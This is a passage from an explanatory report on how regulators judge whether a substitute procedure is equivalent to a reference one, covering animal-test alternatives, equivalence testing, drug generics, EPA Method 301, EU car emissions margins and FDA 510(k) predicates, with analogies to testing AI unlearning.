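Harmless chemicals were also scarce by the mouse test's standard, at 33 out of 168, partly because the experts accepted a negative result only if the study had used a high enough dose or had a good reason not to. A later analysis with looser criteria added more supposedly harmless chemicals, and the specificity of the new approaches fell markedly. The experts kept the strict criteria, which they had agreed on before they saw that result. They were probably right, since a mouse study at a low dose can easily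 miss a sensitiser. Still, a substitute's score can depend as much on the choice of reference cases as on the substitute itself.

### An animal test that disagrees with itself

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a different problem with its reference procedure, which sometimes gave conflicting results for the same chemical. The agency has to screen about 10,000 pesticides and drinking-water contaminants for effects on hormones, including whether they imitate oestrogen.

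The usual animal test for this is the uterotrophic assay. Researchers give the chemical for at least three days to young female rats, or to adult rodents without ovaries, and then weigh the uterus, which grows in response to oestrogen. Kleinstreuer, Ceger and colleagues (2015), in *A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity*, call it the "gold standard" for identifying these chemicals.

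The EPA's substitute combines 18 fast laboratory tests. Some check whether a chemical attaches to the oestrogen receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts, and others check later steps, such as genes switching on or cells multiplying. A computer model discounts misleading signals, such as those from dying cells, and produces a score, where 0 means no activity and 1 matches the natural hormone. A score of at least 0.1 counts as positive, and anything between 0 and 0.1 is inconclusive.

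In 2015, Browne, Judson and colleagues, in *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model*, announced that the EPA was accepting the model's results for 1,812 chemicals. The results could replace the uterotrophic assay and two slower laboratory tests. The researchers had compared the model with three main sets of reference results:

- It was 93% accurate on 40 chemicals whose activity other laboratory tests had already established.
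- It was 86% accurate on 43 chemicals with at least two animal studies to support their classification.
- It was 84% accurate on 103 chemicals with at least one animal study that met basic quality criteria.

The last figure was wrong. Browne, Judson and colleagues (2017) lowered it to 81%, or 83 of 103, in *Correction to Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model*. They had rounded scores just above 0.05 up to 0.1 and counted them as positive for the smaller sets, but not for the larger set. The correction was small and didn't change their conclusion, but it suggests that a regulator should ask for the raw scores and repeat the calculation, since the real cut-off was about half the one in the original paper.

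Kleinstreuer and colleagues found that the animal studies often contradicted one another, so an accuracy of 81% may be better than it seems for a test meant to replace them. Of 70 chemicals with at least two comparable studies, 18 (26%) had both a positive and a negative result. The most striking case was bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. A daily injection of 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had an effect in one study of young rats, while 1,000 milligrams per kilogram had none in another.

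Many of these conflicts had ordinary causes, such as a different species, a lower dose, or feeding the chemical to the animals instead of injecting it. Others arose by chance. For example, two studies gave the same dose of diethylstilbestrol, a powerful synthetic oestrogen. The uterus grew by about 30% in one and 20% in the other, and only the first result was statistically significant.

No substitute can match every result of a reference procedure when those results conflict. Browne and colleagues rightly make this point in defence of their model, but the 26% is the share of chemicals with conflicting results, not the chance that a second study contradicts the first. One conflicting study was enough to put a chemical in that group, so much-studied chemicals were more likely to end up there. Genistein, a compound in soya, had 27 positive studies and one negative, so two picked at random would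 agree 93% of the time. For bisphenol A, with 37 positive and six negative, the figure is 75%. The best score a substitute could reach therefore depends on the chemicals, and it may well be above 81%.

The 43 chemicals with at least two supporting studies are a better guide because their reference results are more reliable. The model correctly identified 29 of the 30 active chemicals. The one it missed evaporates easily, so the laboratory cells may have received less of it than the researchers intended. Most of the model's other errors on this set were very low scores for inactive chemicals.

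A further comparison, with 49 pesticide chemicals that the EPA had already ordered companies to test, is much less informative because none was clearly positive in the older tests. A model that predicted a negative result for every chemical would have scored 100%. The reference set for skin allergy had the opposite problem, with too few harmless chemicals.

The EPA also limited what the model could replace. The laboratory tests may miss chemicals that become active only after the body converts them into something else, so Browne and colleagues didn't propose dropping a longer test in which rats swallow the chemical.

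### When the substitute disappears

The EPA can no longer repeat the whole procedure because the original set of tests was unavailable by 2024, according to *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation*, a study by Nelms, Antonijevic and colleagues that has several EPA authors. Researchers had found a shorter version with four tests that nearly reproduced the full model's results, but one of those four is also unavailable.

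The EPA still accepts the existing results for the 1,812 chemicals, which is reasonable because losing a test doesn't make its old results wrong. But a company with a new chemical can't get the same treatment unless someone finds replacement tests and shows that they work. Replacing tests also carries a risk, as the four-test version illustrates. Researchers chose it for its agreement with the full model, so it could share any mistakes that the model makes about animals or people. When a regulator accepts a substitute that it will need for years, it should find out who supplies the materials and what happens if the supplier stops.

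### What the OECD asks of a new method

Guidance Document 34 (OECD, 2005) sets out how to check a new test before regulators rely on it. Under its definitions, a test is *reliable* if it gives the same result when laboratories repeat it, and *relevant* if it measures or predicts the effect that matters for a particular purpose. The mouse test for skin allergy is fairly reliable, but its relevance to people is in doubt. The uterotrophic assay has a problem with reliability.

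According to the document, the developer of a new test should explain why regulators need it, how its result relates to the harm in question and where the test doesn't work. The developer must provide a detailed public protocol and show how much results vary within and between laboratories. The test must also perform well on reference chemicals, preferably with their names hidden from the people running it. The developer should compare the results with existing data, including data from the species the rule is meant to protect, and make all the data available for review. Reviewers should have no stake in the outcome.

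A test that replaces an existing one should produce data that are "at least as useful as, and preferably better than" the old data. The people running the study should decide at the start how much variation and disagreement they will accept, just as they should fix the margin before the comparison.

The document advises developers to use reference data from the existing test and, where feasible, from the species of interest. It warns that human data on harmless chemicals are scarce, which makes it hard to work out how often a test raises false alarms. The skin allergy experts later ran into this problem. When there aren't enough human data, animal data become the default. This is often unavoidable, but the regulator should then remember that agreement with the animal test is only indirect evidence about people.

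The OECD is revising the document and should finish in 2027. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a toxicology society's conference programme, the new version will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for these checks. It will also cover fixed combinations of tests, such as the two-out-of-three rule, which the 2005 version handles poorly.

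Among the priorities for the revision, Kovatch lists the question of whether a new test always needs a trial in three or more laboratories with a large set of chemicals. Such trials are expensive, and Browne and colleagues put the traditional process at seven to ten years even for simple tests. They preferred to test more reference chemicals, which gives better evidence of relevance but can't show whether the test works outside the laboratory that developed it. If the OECD relaxes the trial requirement, it will need another check on reliability.

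### From equivalent information to equivalent protection

Skin allergy was a relatively easy case because scientists understand the steps that lead to it and can test several of them separately. For other harms, no combination of cell tests gives the same information as an animal study. A study of reproductive toxicity, for example, can follow animals through mating, pregnancy and the growth of their young. A cell test might show that a chemical disturbs a hormone, but it can't produce a litter size to compare with the animal result.

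The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (June 2026) therefore changes the aim for complex harms, such as reproductive damage or the effects of repeated doses. Earlier efforts tried to obtain equivalent information without animals. The roadmap instead requires "a level of protection equivalent to that of currently established methods".

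This makes sense, since insisting on the same information would rule out every substitute that works differently, however safe it was. But somebody then has to find out how much protection the animal tests provide. The tests miss some harms and raise some false alarms, and a regulator may also add safety factors that make up for some of the misses. The roadmap's long-term tasks include measuring how much protection traditional assessments give. Until that work is done, neither a company nor a regulator can easily prove whether a substitute is equivalent.

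The roadmap describes protection as adequate when society finds the remaining risk acceptable, or at least tolerable, given the benefits. That is partly a political judgement. Toxicologists can estimate how many harmful chemicals a set of tests would miss, but they have no special authority to decide how many society should accept.

### Inferring a hazard from a similar chemical

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company can sometimes avoid a new test by inferring a chemical's hazard from existing tests on a similar one. Toxicologists call this *read-across*. Annex XI of the law requires the two structures to be similar enough that the chemicals probably have similar properties, or properties that follow a regular pattern. A company can argue this from a shared chemical group, shared precursors or breakdown products, or a steady trend across a family of chemicals.

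The borrowed result must also be good enough to classify the chemical or assess its risk. It has to cover the main things the missing test would have measured, over a comparable or longer exposure period. The company must document the whole argument.

Bisphenols A, B, S and AF have related structures, and in the oestrogen data all four were active in at least two animal studies. It would be reasonable to suspect that a fifth bisphenol is active too. Inferring how strong its effect is would be much riskier, because bisphenol AF scored 0.55 in Browne and colleagues' model and bisphenol S only 0.26.

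The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) often rejects read-across, commonly because a company has shown that two chemicals have similar structures without giving enough evidence that they behave alike in the body. ECHA has good reason to be strict, because one poor study can mislead a regulator about every chemical assessed using its results. But the European Commission wants ECHA to accept companies' proposals for animal tests only as a last resort, which will probably lead to more read-across.

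### Questions to ask of a reference procedure

A weak reference procedure doesn't justify accepting any substitute that disagrees with it, because the substitute may be wrong as well. The regulator needs some other evidence about which one is right. For skin allergy, that was human data on a smaller number of chemicals. For oestrogen, it was a set of chemicals with more than one animal study behind them. Before the comparison begins, a regulator can ask:

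1. **What is the procedure supposed to tell us, and has anyone checked it against that?** The harm to people matters more than the reading in a mouse. Retraining an AI model needs the same check, because it can leave in place information that the forget set shared with other data.
2. **How often does it agree with itself?** The regulator should ask for repeat runs under the same conditions and work out how well a perfect substitute could score.
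3. **In which direction does it err?** If it raises many false alarms, a more accurate substitute may still let through more harmful products.
4. **How many safe and unsafe cases does its record include?** A large total can hide a handful of one kind.
5. **What happened to the unclear results?** The regulator should see the figures with and without them, and know who has to resolve them.
6. **Did anyone use the reference procedure's results to build the substitute?** If so, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that either is right.
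7. **Will both procedures still be available in five years?** If the reference procedure disappears, nobody can recheck the substitute against it. If the substitute disappears, the regulator needs another way to assess new products.

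## Setting the permitted difference and testing for it

Companies often try to prove that a substitute is good enough by running it alongside the reference procedure and reporting "no significant difference." That result may only mean that the company collected too little data to find a difference, so it doesn't establish equivalence. A regulator needs a test of whether the difference is within a permitted margin, and it has to choose that margin before anyone can run the test.

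### Why "no significant difference" proves little

An analyst running a significance test first assumes that the two procedures are identical. She then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and calls the gap significant if the answer is below 5%. In a small study, chance can produce large gaps, so even a large gap may not be significant.

Suppose testers try to get one patient's diagnosis out of two models, using 200 prompts on each. The retrained model reveals it 6 times and the unlearned model 14 times. The unlearned model leaks more than twice as often, but the difference is not statistically significant. If developers could pass by reporting a result like this, they would have a good reason to test as little as possible.

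An *equivalence test* requires the developer to show that the difference is small enough. The regulator sets the margin, and the analyst calculates a confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. The substitute passes only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Analysts usually use a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end, so a substitute whose true difference is as large as the margin has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

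In a larger invented study, the retrained model reveals the diagnosis in 3.0% of trials and the unlearned model in 3.6%. The regulator's margin is 1 percentage point. With *n* trials per model, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is

√[(0.030 × 0.970 + 0.036 × 0.964) / *n*]

and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed 0.6 points.

| Trials per model | Times revealed (retrained, unlearned) | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
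|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60, 72 | −0.3 to 1.5 points | No | Not shown |
| 20,000 | 600, 720 | 0.3 to 0.9 points | Yes | Yes |

The larger study shows that the unlearned model leaks more, but that the extra leakage is within what the regulator agreed to tolerate. The smaller study doesn't show that the edit is bad, because with 2,000 trials per model even a perfect edit would pass only about one time in six. A perfect edit would need about 5,000 trials per model for an 80% chance of passing, while one that was truly 0.6 points worse would need about 25,000. Better substitutes therefore need fewer trials, which is a sensible incentive to improve them.

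More trials can't remove every source of uncertainty, though. Running one prompt 20,000 times would tell the testers very little about other prompts. Retrained models also vary, so a second one might reveal the diagnosis in 2.5% or 3.5% of trials, and testers can measure that variation only by training several.

### The rule for generic drugs

Medicines regulators have used equivalence tests for decades. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the original works. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the concentration of the drug in their blood over time. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80% and 125% for both total exposure and peak concentration. These limits are symmetrical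 for a ratio, because if the generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic.

The limits apply to the whole interval, not only to the average, so a generic that delivered 20% less of the drug would almost never pass, although people sometimes think the rule allows it. A generic that averaged 92%, with an interval from 84% to 101%, would pass, but one that averaged 85%, with an interval from 78% to 93%, would fail.

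The 20% limit is based on a judgement that smaller differences in exposure rarely matter to patients. For drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous, regulators set narrower limits, such as 90% to 111% in the EU.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to let a generic pass if a study found no significant difference, provided the study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the agency, compared this rule with the interval approach. Under the old rule, even among studies that met the size requirement, a generic could pass in a noisier study when it would fail in a more precise one. The FDA later adopted the interval approach.

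### Margins that apply in one direction

Differences in both directions count if the law requires an equivalent result. But if it requires equivalent protection, the regulator only has to rule out a substitute that is too much worse, because patients lose nothing if the unlearned model reveals their diagnoses less often than the retrained one. The suitable test is then a *non-inferiority test*, which requires only the unfavourable end of the interval to be inside the margin. In the larger study above, that end is 0.9 points.

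Drug regulators often set non-inferiority margins using results from older trials. Suppose an antibiotic reduced deaths from an infection by 12 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a confidence interval from 8 to 16. A company now wants approval for a new antibiotic that it has compared only with the old one. The regulator starts from the cautious end of the interval, 8 points, because a new drug that was 8 points worse than the old one might be no better than a placebo. It then decides how much of that benefit the new drug must keep, commonly half, which here gives a margin of 4 points. The regulator gets the 8 points from data but has to judge how much benefit patients should give up for other advantages, such as milder side effects.

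The same reasoning applies to unlearning. The benefit of retraining is the fall in disclosures compared with the original model. If the original model reveals the diagnosis in 20% of trials and the retrained model reveals it in 3%, the benefit is 17 points, and a margin of 1 point gives up about 6% of it. But if the original reveals it in only 5% of trials, the benefit is 2 points, and the same margin gives up half of it.

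Careless work can help a product pass a non-inferiority test, a weakness that significance tests mostly lack. If patients in a drug trial forget to take their pills, the two groups will have similar results however different the drugs are. Similarly, if the testers' prompts are weak, they will extract nothing from either model, and the interval will be narrow and close to zero. The testers should therefore first show that the same prompts extract the letters from the original model. They could also look for records that the developer planted in the training data for this purpose.

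### Method 301 for pollution tests

US factories and power stations often have to measure their pollution with a method chosen by the EPA. An operator that prefers another method needs the agency's written approval and normally has to test it under EPA's *Method 301* (2020). The operator must measure the method's bias and *precision* (how much repeated readings scatter).

It can do this by adding a known quantity of the pollutant to its samples, usually equal to the legal limit, and checking how much the new method detects. This avoids the problem with the mouse test for skin allergy, because a chemist who has added 100 units knows the right answer without trusting an older method. If the added pollutant carries an isotope label, the instrument can distinguish it from pollution already in the sample, and the operator needs 12 samples.

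The alternative is to compare the new method with one that is already validated. Four probes, arranged in a six-centimetre square, draw gas from the chimney at the same time, two for each method. The operator does this six times, for 24 samples. The gas changes from minute to minute, so if the methods were sampled at different times, the operator could mistake those changes for differences between the methods.

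The size of the bias then determines where the operator can use the method:

- **Up to 10%:** The method can qualify for use at many sites. The operator must also show that it tolerates small changes in conditions, such as temperature and sampling rate.
- **More than 10% and up to 30%:** The operator can use it only at the site where it ran the test, and must correct every later reading. If the method finds 80 units when there are 100, for example, the operator multiplies its readings by 1.25.
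- **More than 30%:** The EPA rejects the method.

EPA's *Revisions to Method 301* (2018), which introduced the distinction between one site and many, explains that a correction factor from one site is not appropriate for others, because the bias may come from something peculiar to that chimney's gas. An AI regulator could likewise accept a substitute with a larger but well-measured bias within a narrower scope.

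A group representing electricity companies objected that the 10% limit was unachievable at low concentrations, where 10% is a tiny amount. It wanted the option of a fixed margin in absolute units. The EPA refused, partly because one fixed margin could hardly suit so many pollutants and industries. It suggested testing at dirtier sites and said it could waive requirements in particular cases.

AI regulators will face the same choice. Suppose the margin is 10% of the retrained model's disclosure rate, and the unlearned model in fact has the same rate. For about an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs roughly 55,000 trials per model if the rate is 3%, and 1.7 million if it is 0.1%. A fixed margin of 1 percentage point needs far fewer trials, but at a rate of 0.1% it would let the unlearned model leak up to eleven times as often as the retrained one.

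### How noise can hide bias

Method 301 has a flaw much like the one in the FDA's old rule. Before comparing the bias with the 10% limit, the operator checks whether it is statistically significant. With 12 labelled samples, the calculation is

*t* = |bias| / (standard deviation / √12)

where the standard deviation measures the scatter of the readings. If *t* is 2.201 or less, the bias isn't significant and the method's instructions treat it as acceptable, so the operator never has to compare it with the limit. Scatter makes *t* smaller, which means that a noisy method can get away with more bias.

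A more precise method can get a worse result than a less precise one with the same bias. Suppose an operator adds 100 units and tests two methods, both of which give an average reading of 89. One has a standard deviation of 17.8 units, or 20% of its average reading, which is the most that the EPA permits. Its *t* is 2.14, so its bias of 11% counts as acceptable. The other has a standard deviation of 5 units and a *t* of 7.6, so the operator has to compare its bias with the 10% limit. Because the bias is over the limit, the operator can use the method only at that site and with a correction.

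At the maximum permitted scatter, a method could read about 11% too low or nearly 15% too high without the bias being statistically significant. Reading low is more dangerous because it makes a factory look cleaner than it is. A larger bias can go undetected when the operator compares two methods, because there are only six sets of samples and the critical value is 2.571. If both methods scatter by 20%, an average difference of up to 21% may not be significant. Elsewhere, Method 301 sets a flat limit of 10% for use at many sites, so the agency would have grounds to refuse a method with a bias this large. But an operator who followed the calculations step by step would conclude that the method had passed.

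The EPA knew about part of this problem. In 2018 it noted that "poor precision makes it difficult to detect potential bias" and stopped making allowances for methods with scatter between 20% and 50%. It also raised the minimum number of samples for comparing methods from 16 or 18, depending on the design, to 24. Both changes reduce the amount of bias that can go undetected, but a noisy method still has an advantage.

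An equivalence test would remove that advantage. The operator would have to show that the 90% interval for the bias lies entirely between −10% and +10%. The noisy method would fail because its interval runs from about −20% to −2%. The precise method would also fail, with an interval from about −14% to −8%, but it would pass if it found 95 units on average. A method with a standard deviation of 20 units couldn't pass with 12 samples even if it had no bias, so its operator would have to take more samples or find a more precise instrument.

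### The EU's conformity factor for car emissions

A regulator can also go wrong by using the margin for two purposes at once, as the EU did when it began testing car emissions on the road.

Under the EU's Euro 6 standard, a diesel car may emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. For years, approval depended on a laboratory test, but cars emitted far more on the road. The European Commission began developing a road test in 2011 and adopted binding limits for it in 2016, after the Volkswagen scandal. In this test, a portable instrument in the car measures the exhaust during an ordinary drive. Because such instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment, the Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor". The factor was 2.1 at first, so a car could pass with a reading of 168 milligrams per kilometre. It was due to fall to 1.5, which would lower the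 highest passing reading to 120.

Only part of this was an allowance for measurement error. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) says the two steps were meant "to allow manufacturers to gradually adapt". It describes only the later, lower factor as full compliance with the limit of 80 plus a margin for the portable instruments. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) similarly says the factor "includes a margin" for measurement. In effect, manufacturers got a temporarily higher limit presented as a technical correction. At 168, it was barely stricter than the limit of 180 under the previous standard, Euro 5.

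Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court and won in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union ruled that the emission limits were an essential element of a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities*, 2018). The Commission could write the test procedure but had no power to change the limits, and multiplying them by a factor changed them.

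The court added that, even if technical problems justified some adjustment, this one was so large that nobody could tell whether a car met the standard. If the instruments were as inaccurate as the Commission suggested, a reading of 120 could come from a car emitting 80, 120 or 160. The Commission had also defended the temporary factor partly by arguing that results varied from one drive to another. The judges replied that such variation should be dealt with by making the test drive more representative or running more tests. They also distinguished between correcting a reading for known instrument error, which leaves the limit unchanged, and raising the limit.

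Tatì (2020), in *Cities’ Legal Actions in the EU*, sees the case as evidence of regulatory capture, with uncertainty "hidden behind technicalities". Regulatory capture is hard to establish from the judgment, which was about the Commission's powers and not its motives. The concession to manufacturers was hardly hidden, since it was in the regulation's preamble, but the factor of 2.1 alone did not show how much of it was for the instruments and how much for the industry.

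Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed the 2018 judgment in the cities' favour, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice set it aside. The cities had argued that the regulation prevented them from restricting traffic by cars that had passed the road test. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the regulation governed the sale and registration of new vehicles and left cities free to restrict local traffic. It was therefore not of direct concern to the cities, and they had no right to challenge it. The court dismissed their case without deciding whether the factors were lawful. The 2018 judgment no longer has legal force, but its reasoning about measurement is still persuasive.

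Legislators didn't settle the matter either. In 2019 the Commission proposed a law to reinstate the factors. The European Parliament voted 485 to 169 to amend the proposal, according to its *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2020). DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules, reports that Parliament wanted the allowance to end by 30 September 2022, but the Council thought the instruments were still too inaccurate for that. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, lists the proposal as lapsed or withdrawn.

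Better evidence about the instruments did more to reduce the allowance than the litigation did. The Commission had promised to review the factor every year, and it cut the planned factor from 1.5 to 1.43 before it took effect. Its research centre then estimated that the margin for instrument error could fall from 43% to 32% in 2020, and to 23% in 2021. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023), the Commission gave these reviews as its reason for lowering the margins further. The new margin for nitrogen oxides is 10%, equivalent to a reading of about 88, but the Commission changed the calculation at the same time, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Under the new rules a car's final result must not exceed the emission limit itself, and DieselNet notes that the old factors have become error margins for the instruments, which is close to the distinction the judges drew in 2018.

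### Who should set the margin, and from what harm

The company asking for acceptance shouldn't set the margin, because a generous margin saves it money. The AI Office should therefore look closely at the safety margins that companies choose under the EU's code of practice for AI models. A technical agency is well placed to estimate measurement error, but whoever has the legal authority to set the level of protection should decide how much additional harm the public should accept. Publishing the two numbers separately keeps a concession to industry from being mistaken for measurement error, and lets the agency reduce the allowance for error as measurement improves.

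Before the comparison begins, the regulator should fix the margin, the prompts or sampling method, the number of trials and the grounds for discarding a result. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until the substitute passed. A substitute whose true difference is exactly at the margin has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Developers should therefore have to report every attempt.

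The regulator can choose the margin by first deciding how much additional harm it would accept. Suppose it expects people to make 10,000 serious attempts a year to extract patients' diagnoses from the developer's model. A margin of 1 percentage point then means accepting up to 100 more disclosures a year than retraining would allow. That may be tolerable if the disclosures are vague and hard to connect to anyone, but may not be if they include names and HIV status. A regulator that can't accept 100 more disclosures needs a smaller margin, even if the developer then has to pay for many more trials.

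An average can also hide a serious harm to one person. If the letters concern 100 patients, an average increase of 1 point could mean that the model leaks slightly more about everyone, or that it reveals one patient's diagnosis every time and is no worse for the other 99. The judges in the car case similarly observed that every vehicle has to meet the emission limits, not just the average one. For the hospital's letters, the authority could set one margin for the average and a separate ceiling for any single patient.

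## Deciding whether likeness to an accepted product is enough

A regulator can set a margin only if someone has run the reference procedure for comparison. US law lets most makers of medical devices skip that step if their device is similar enough to one already on the market, called a predicate. The predicate may have entered the market the same way, so the chain of predicates can go back decades without reaching a device that anyone tested thoroughly on patients.

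This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale go through it, and defends it as the right approach for most devices.

### The 510(k) test, step by step

A company must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device, and has to wait until the agency finds the device "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The test, which the agency summarises in FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), comes down to five questions:

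1. **Is there a valid predicate?** The company proposes a device that is legally on the market. This can be one that was on sale before the law took effect in May 1976, or one that came through the 510(k) route itself.
2. **Do the two devices have the same intended use?** If they don't, the comparison ends there.
3. **Do they have the same technology?** The FDA looks for significant differences in materials, design, energy source and other features. If it finds none, the new device qualifies.
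4. **Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?** Suppose a company adds a new coating to a guidewire, which doctors thread through an artery. The main questions, such as whether the wire can break, applied to the old wire too. A wire designed to dissolve in the body would raise a question that the old one never did, so the old one couldn't serve as its predicate.
5. **Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?** The FDA first decides whether the test methods are acceptable and then looks at the results. Most are laboratory measurements, and the agency asks for clinical data only in a minority of cases.

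The last question leaves some room for judgement. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence* (2018) allows a device with different technology to carry more risk than its predicate if it also brings more benefit.

A new device that fails the test goes into Class III, the category for the riskiest devices, according to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). The company then normally needs full premarket approval, but it can ask the FDA to put a novel, less risky device in a lower class.

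For full approval, the company has to give reasonable assurance, usually through clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. A device that is as good as a mediocre predicate can therefore pass the 510(k) test and still not qualify for full approval. In principle, a 510(k) device must be at least as good as its predicate overall. But the law sets no numerical margin, and laboratory tests can easily miss a small difference.

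### Equivalent to what?

In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) route, concluded that clearance doesn't establish that a device is safe or effective. Nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale before 1976, so a new device could be equivalent to one of them without being safe or effective. The committee added that it wasn't calling the devices already on the market unsafe. It recommended replacing the route with a new system that would combine checks before and after sale, but the FDA kept the existing one.

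Surgeons were using surgical mesh to repair hernias long before 1976, and those early products became predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for public evidence on the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated 1976, including Mersilene, which had 183 descendants. Six had no summary in the FDA's database, although the law required one. The makers of the other three reported laboratory tests without giving details, and none presented clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders couldn't check the evidence for the meshes that hundreds of later clearances relied on.

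In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, Boston Scientific's pelvic mesh sling for urinary incontinence. In 1998 it cleared a rival sling, Ethicon's TVT, with ProteGen as a predicate (an already accepted device used for comparison). Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen a year later because it was eroding through the vaginal wall in too many patients. TVT kept its clearance, and other companies then used it as a predicate for their own slings.

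The recall didn't prove that TVT was unsafe. Later trials generally supported using TVT for incontinence, and it differed from ProteGen in its material and in how surgeons inserted it. But these differences also make it hard to see why ProteGen was ever good evidence for TVT.

Mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs drop and press into the vagina, had a worse outcome. The FDA began clearing mesh for this use in 2002, again by comparison with earlier products. In 2011 it warned that serious complications were not rare. In 2016 it reclassified prolapse mesh inserted through the vagina as Class III, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it because they hadn't shown that it was safe and effective enough. The material had long been used in hernia repair, but that was weak evidence of how it would behave in the vaginal wall.

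### Do recalled predicates lead to recalled devices?

Researchers looked for a wider pattern in two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) began with 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the most serious kind of recall, for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 devices (44.1%) had a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

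The researchers had picked out devices that failed, so that percentage doesn't show that recalled predicates are dangerous. They therefore compared devices with recalled predicates to matched devices without them. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The other study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), led by Alexander Everhart, covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

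Neither study can establish that the choice of predicate caused the later recall. Infusion pumps, for instance, are complicated and can fail in many ways, and a new pump will naturally have an older pump as its predicate, so both may be recalled simply because they are pumps. Matching and statistical adjustment remove some of this effect but probably not all of it. Whatever the cause, a recalled predicate is a useful and easily found warning for a regulator deciding which devices to examine more closely.

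### The defence of the 510(k) route

The FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 of these recalls in five years, while more than 120,000 devices had gone through the route (National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). This comparison makes recalls look rarer than they are. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, counted about 48,000 clearances from 2008 to 2023, or some 3,000 a year. At that rate, 120,000 clearances would take about 40 years, and many of the older products must have left the market long ago.

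The FDA's broader point is still right, because most cleared devices never have a serious recall. About 1% of all FDA-authorised devices have had Class I recalls, according to researchers quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval*. The share was 0.3% among the 3,194 plastic surgery devices that Dhawan and colleagues studied.

Full approval doesn't prevent recalls either. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that the FDA fully approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had had a serious recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). Serious recalls here include more than Class I recalls, which affected 20 devices (10.4%), so the 10.4% is the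 figure to compare with the 1%.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared the two routes. Of the recalled devices in their data, 97% had come through the 510(k) route, as nearly all devices do. At any given time after authorisation, fully approved devices were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to be recalled and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

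The FDA reserves full approval for devices that can do the most harm if they fail, and nearly a third of those in Mooghali and colleagues' study supported or sustained life. Nobody knows how often the same devices would have failed without clinical trials, so we can't conclude that trials make devices more dangerous.

The study does show a weakness in the reference procedure. The typical recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. Requiring such a trial for every cleared device would be very expensive and would still miss many of the failures that take longer to appear.

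Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a device works. A useless but harmless device may never be recalled, and some recalls only correct a label or fix software. On this evidence, the 510(k) route seems reasonable for simple devices that fail in familiar ways. The case for it is much weaker for implants, which can take years to cause harm and are difficult to remove.

### How small differences add up

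Even if each comparison is fair, a long chain can end far from where it started. Suppose each new device may perform 5% worse than the one before, and every company uses the full allowance. After ten successors, performance is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

of the original, so the last device is about 40% worse than the first. None of the ten companies broke the rule.

The same thing can happen with failure rates. If 2% of the original implants fail within five years and the rate rises by a twentieth with each new implant, the tenth successor will have a failure rate of about 3.3%. This drift is very hard to notice by comparing each implant with the one before it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 250,000 patients per implant. Comparing the tenth successor with the original, where the rise is from 2.0% to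 3.3%, would take only about 2,000 per implant.

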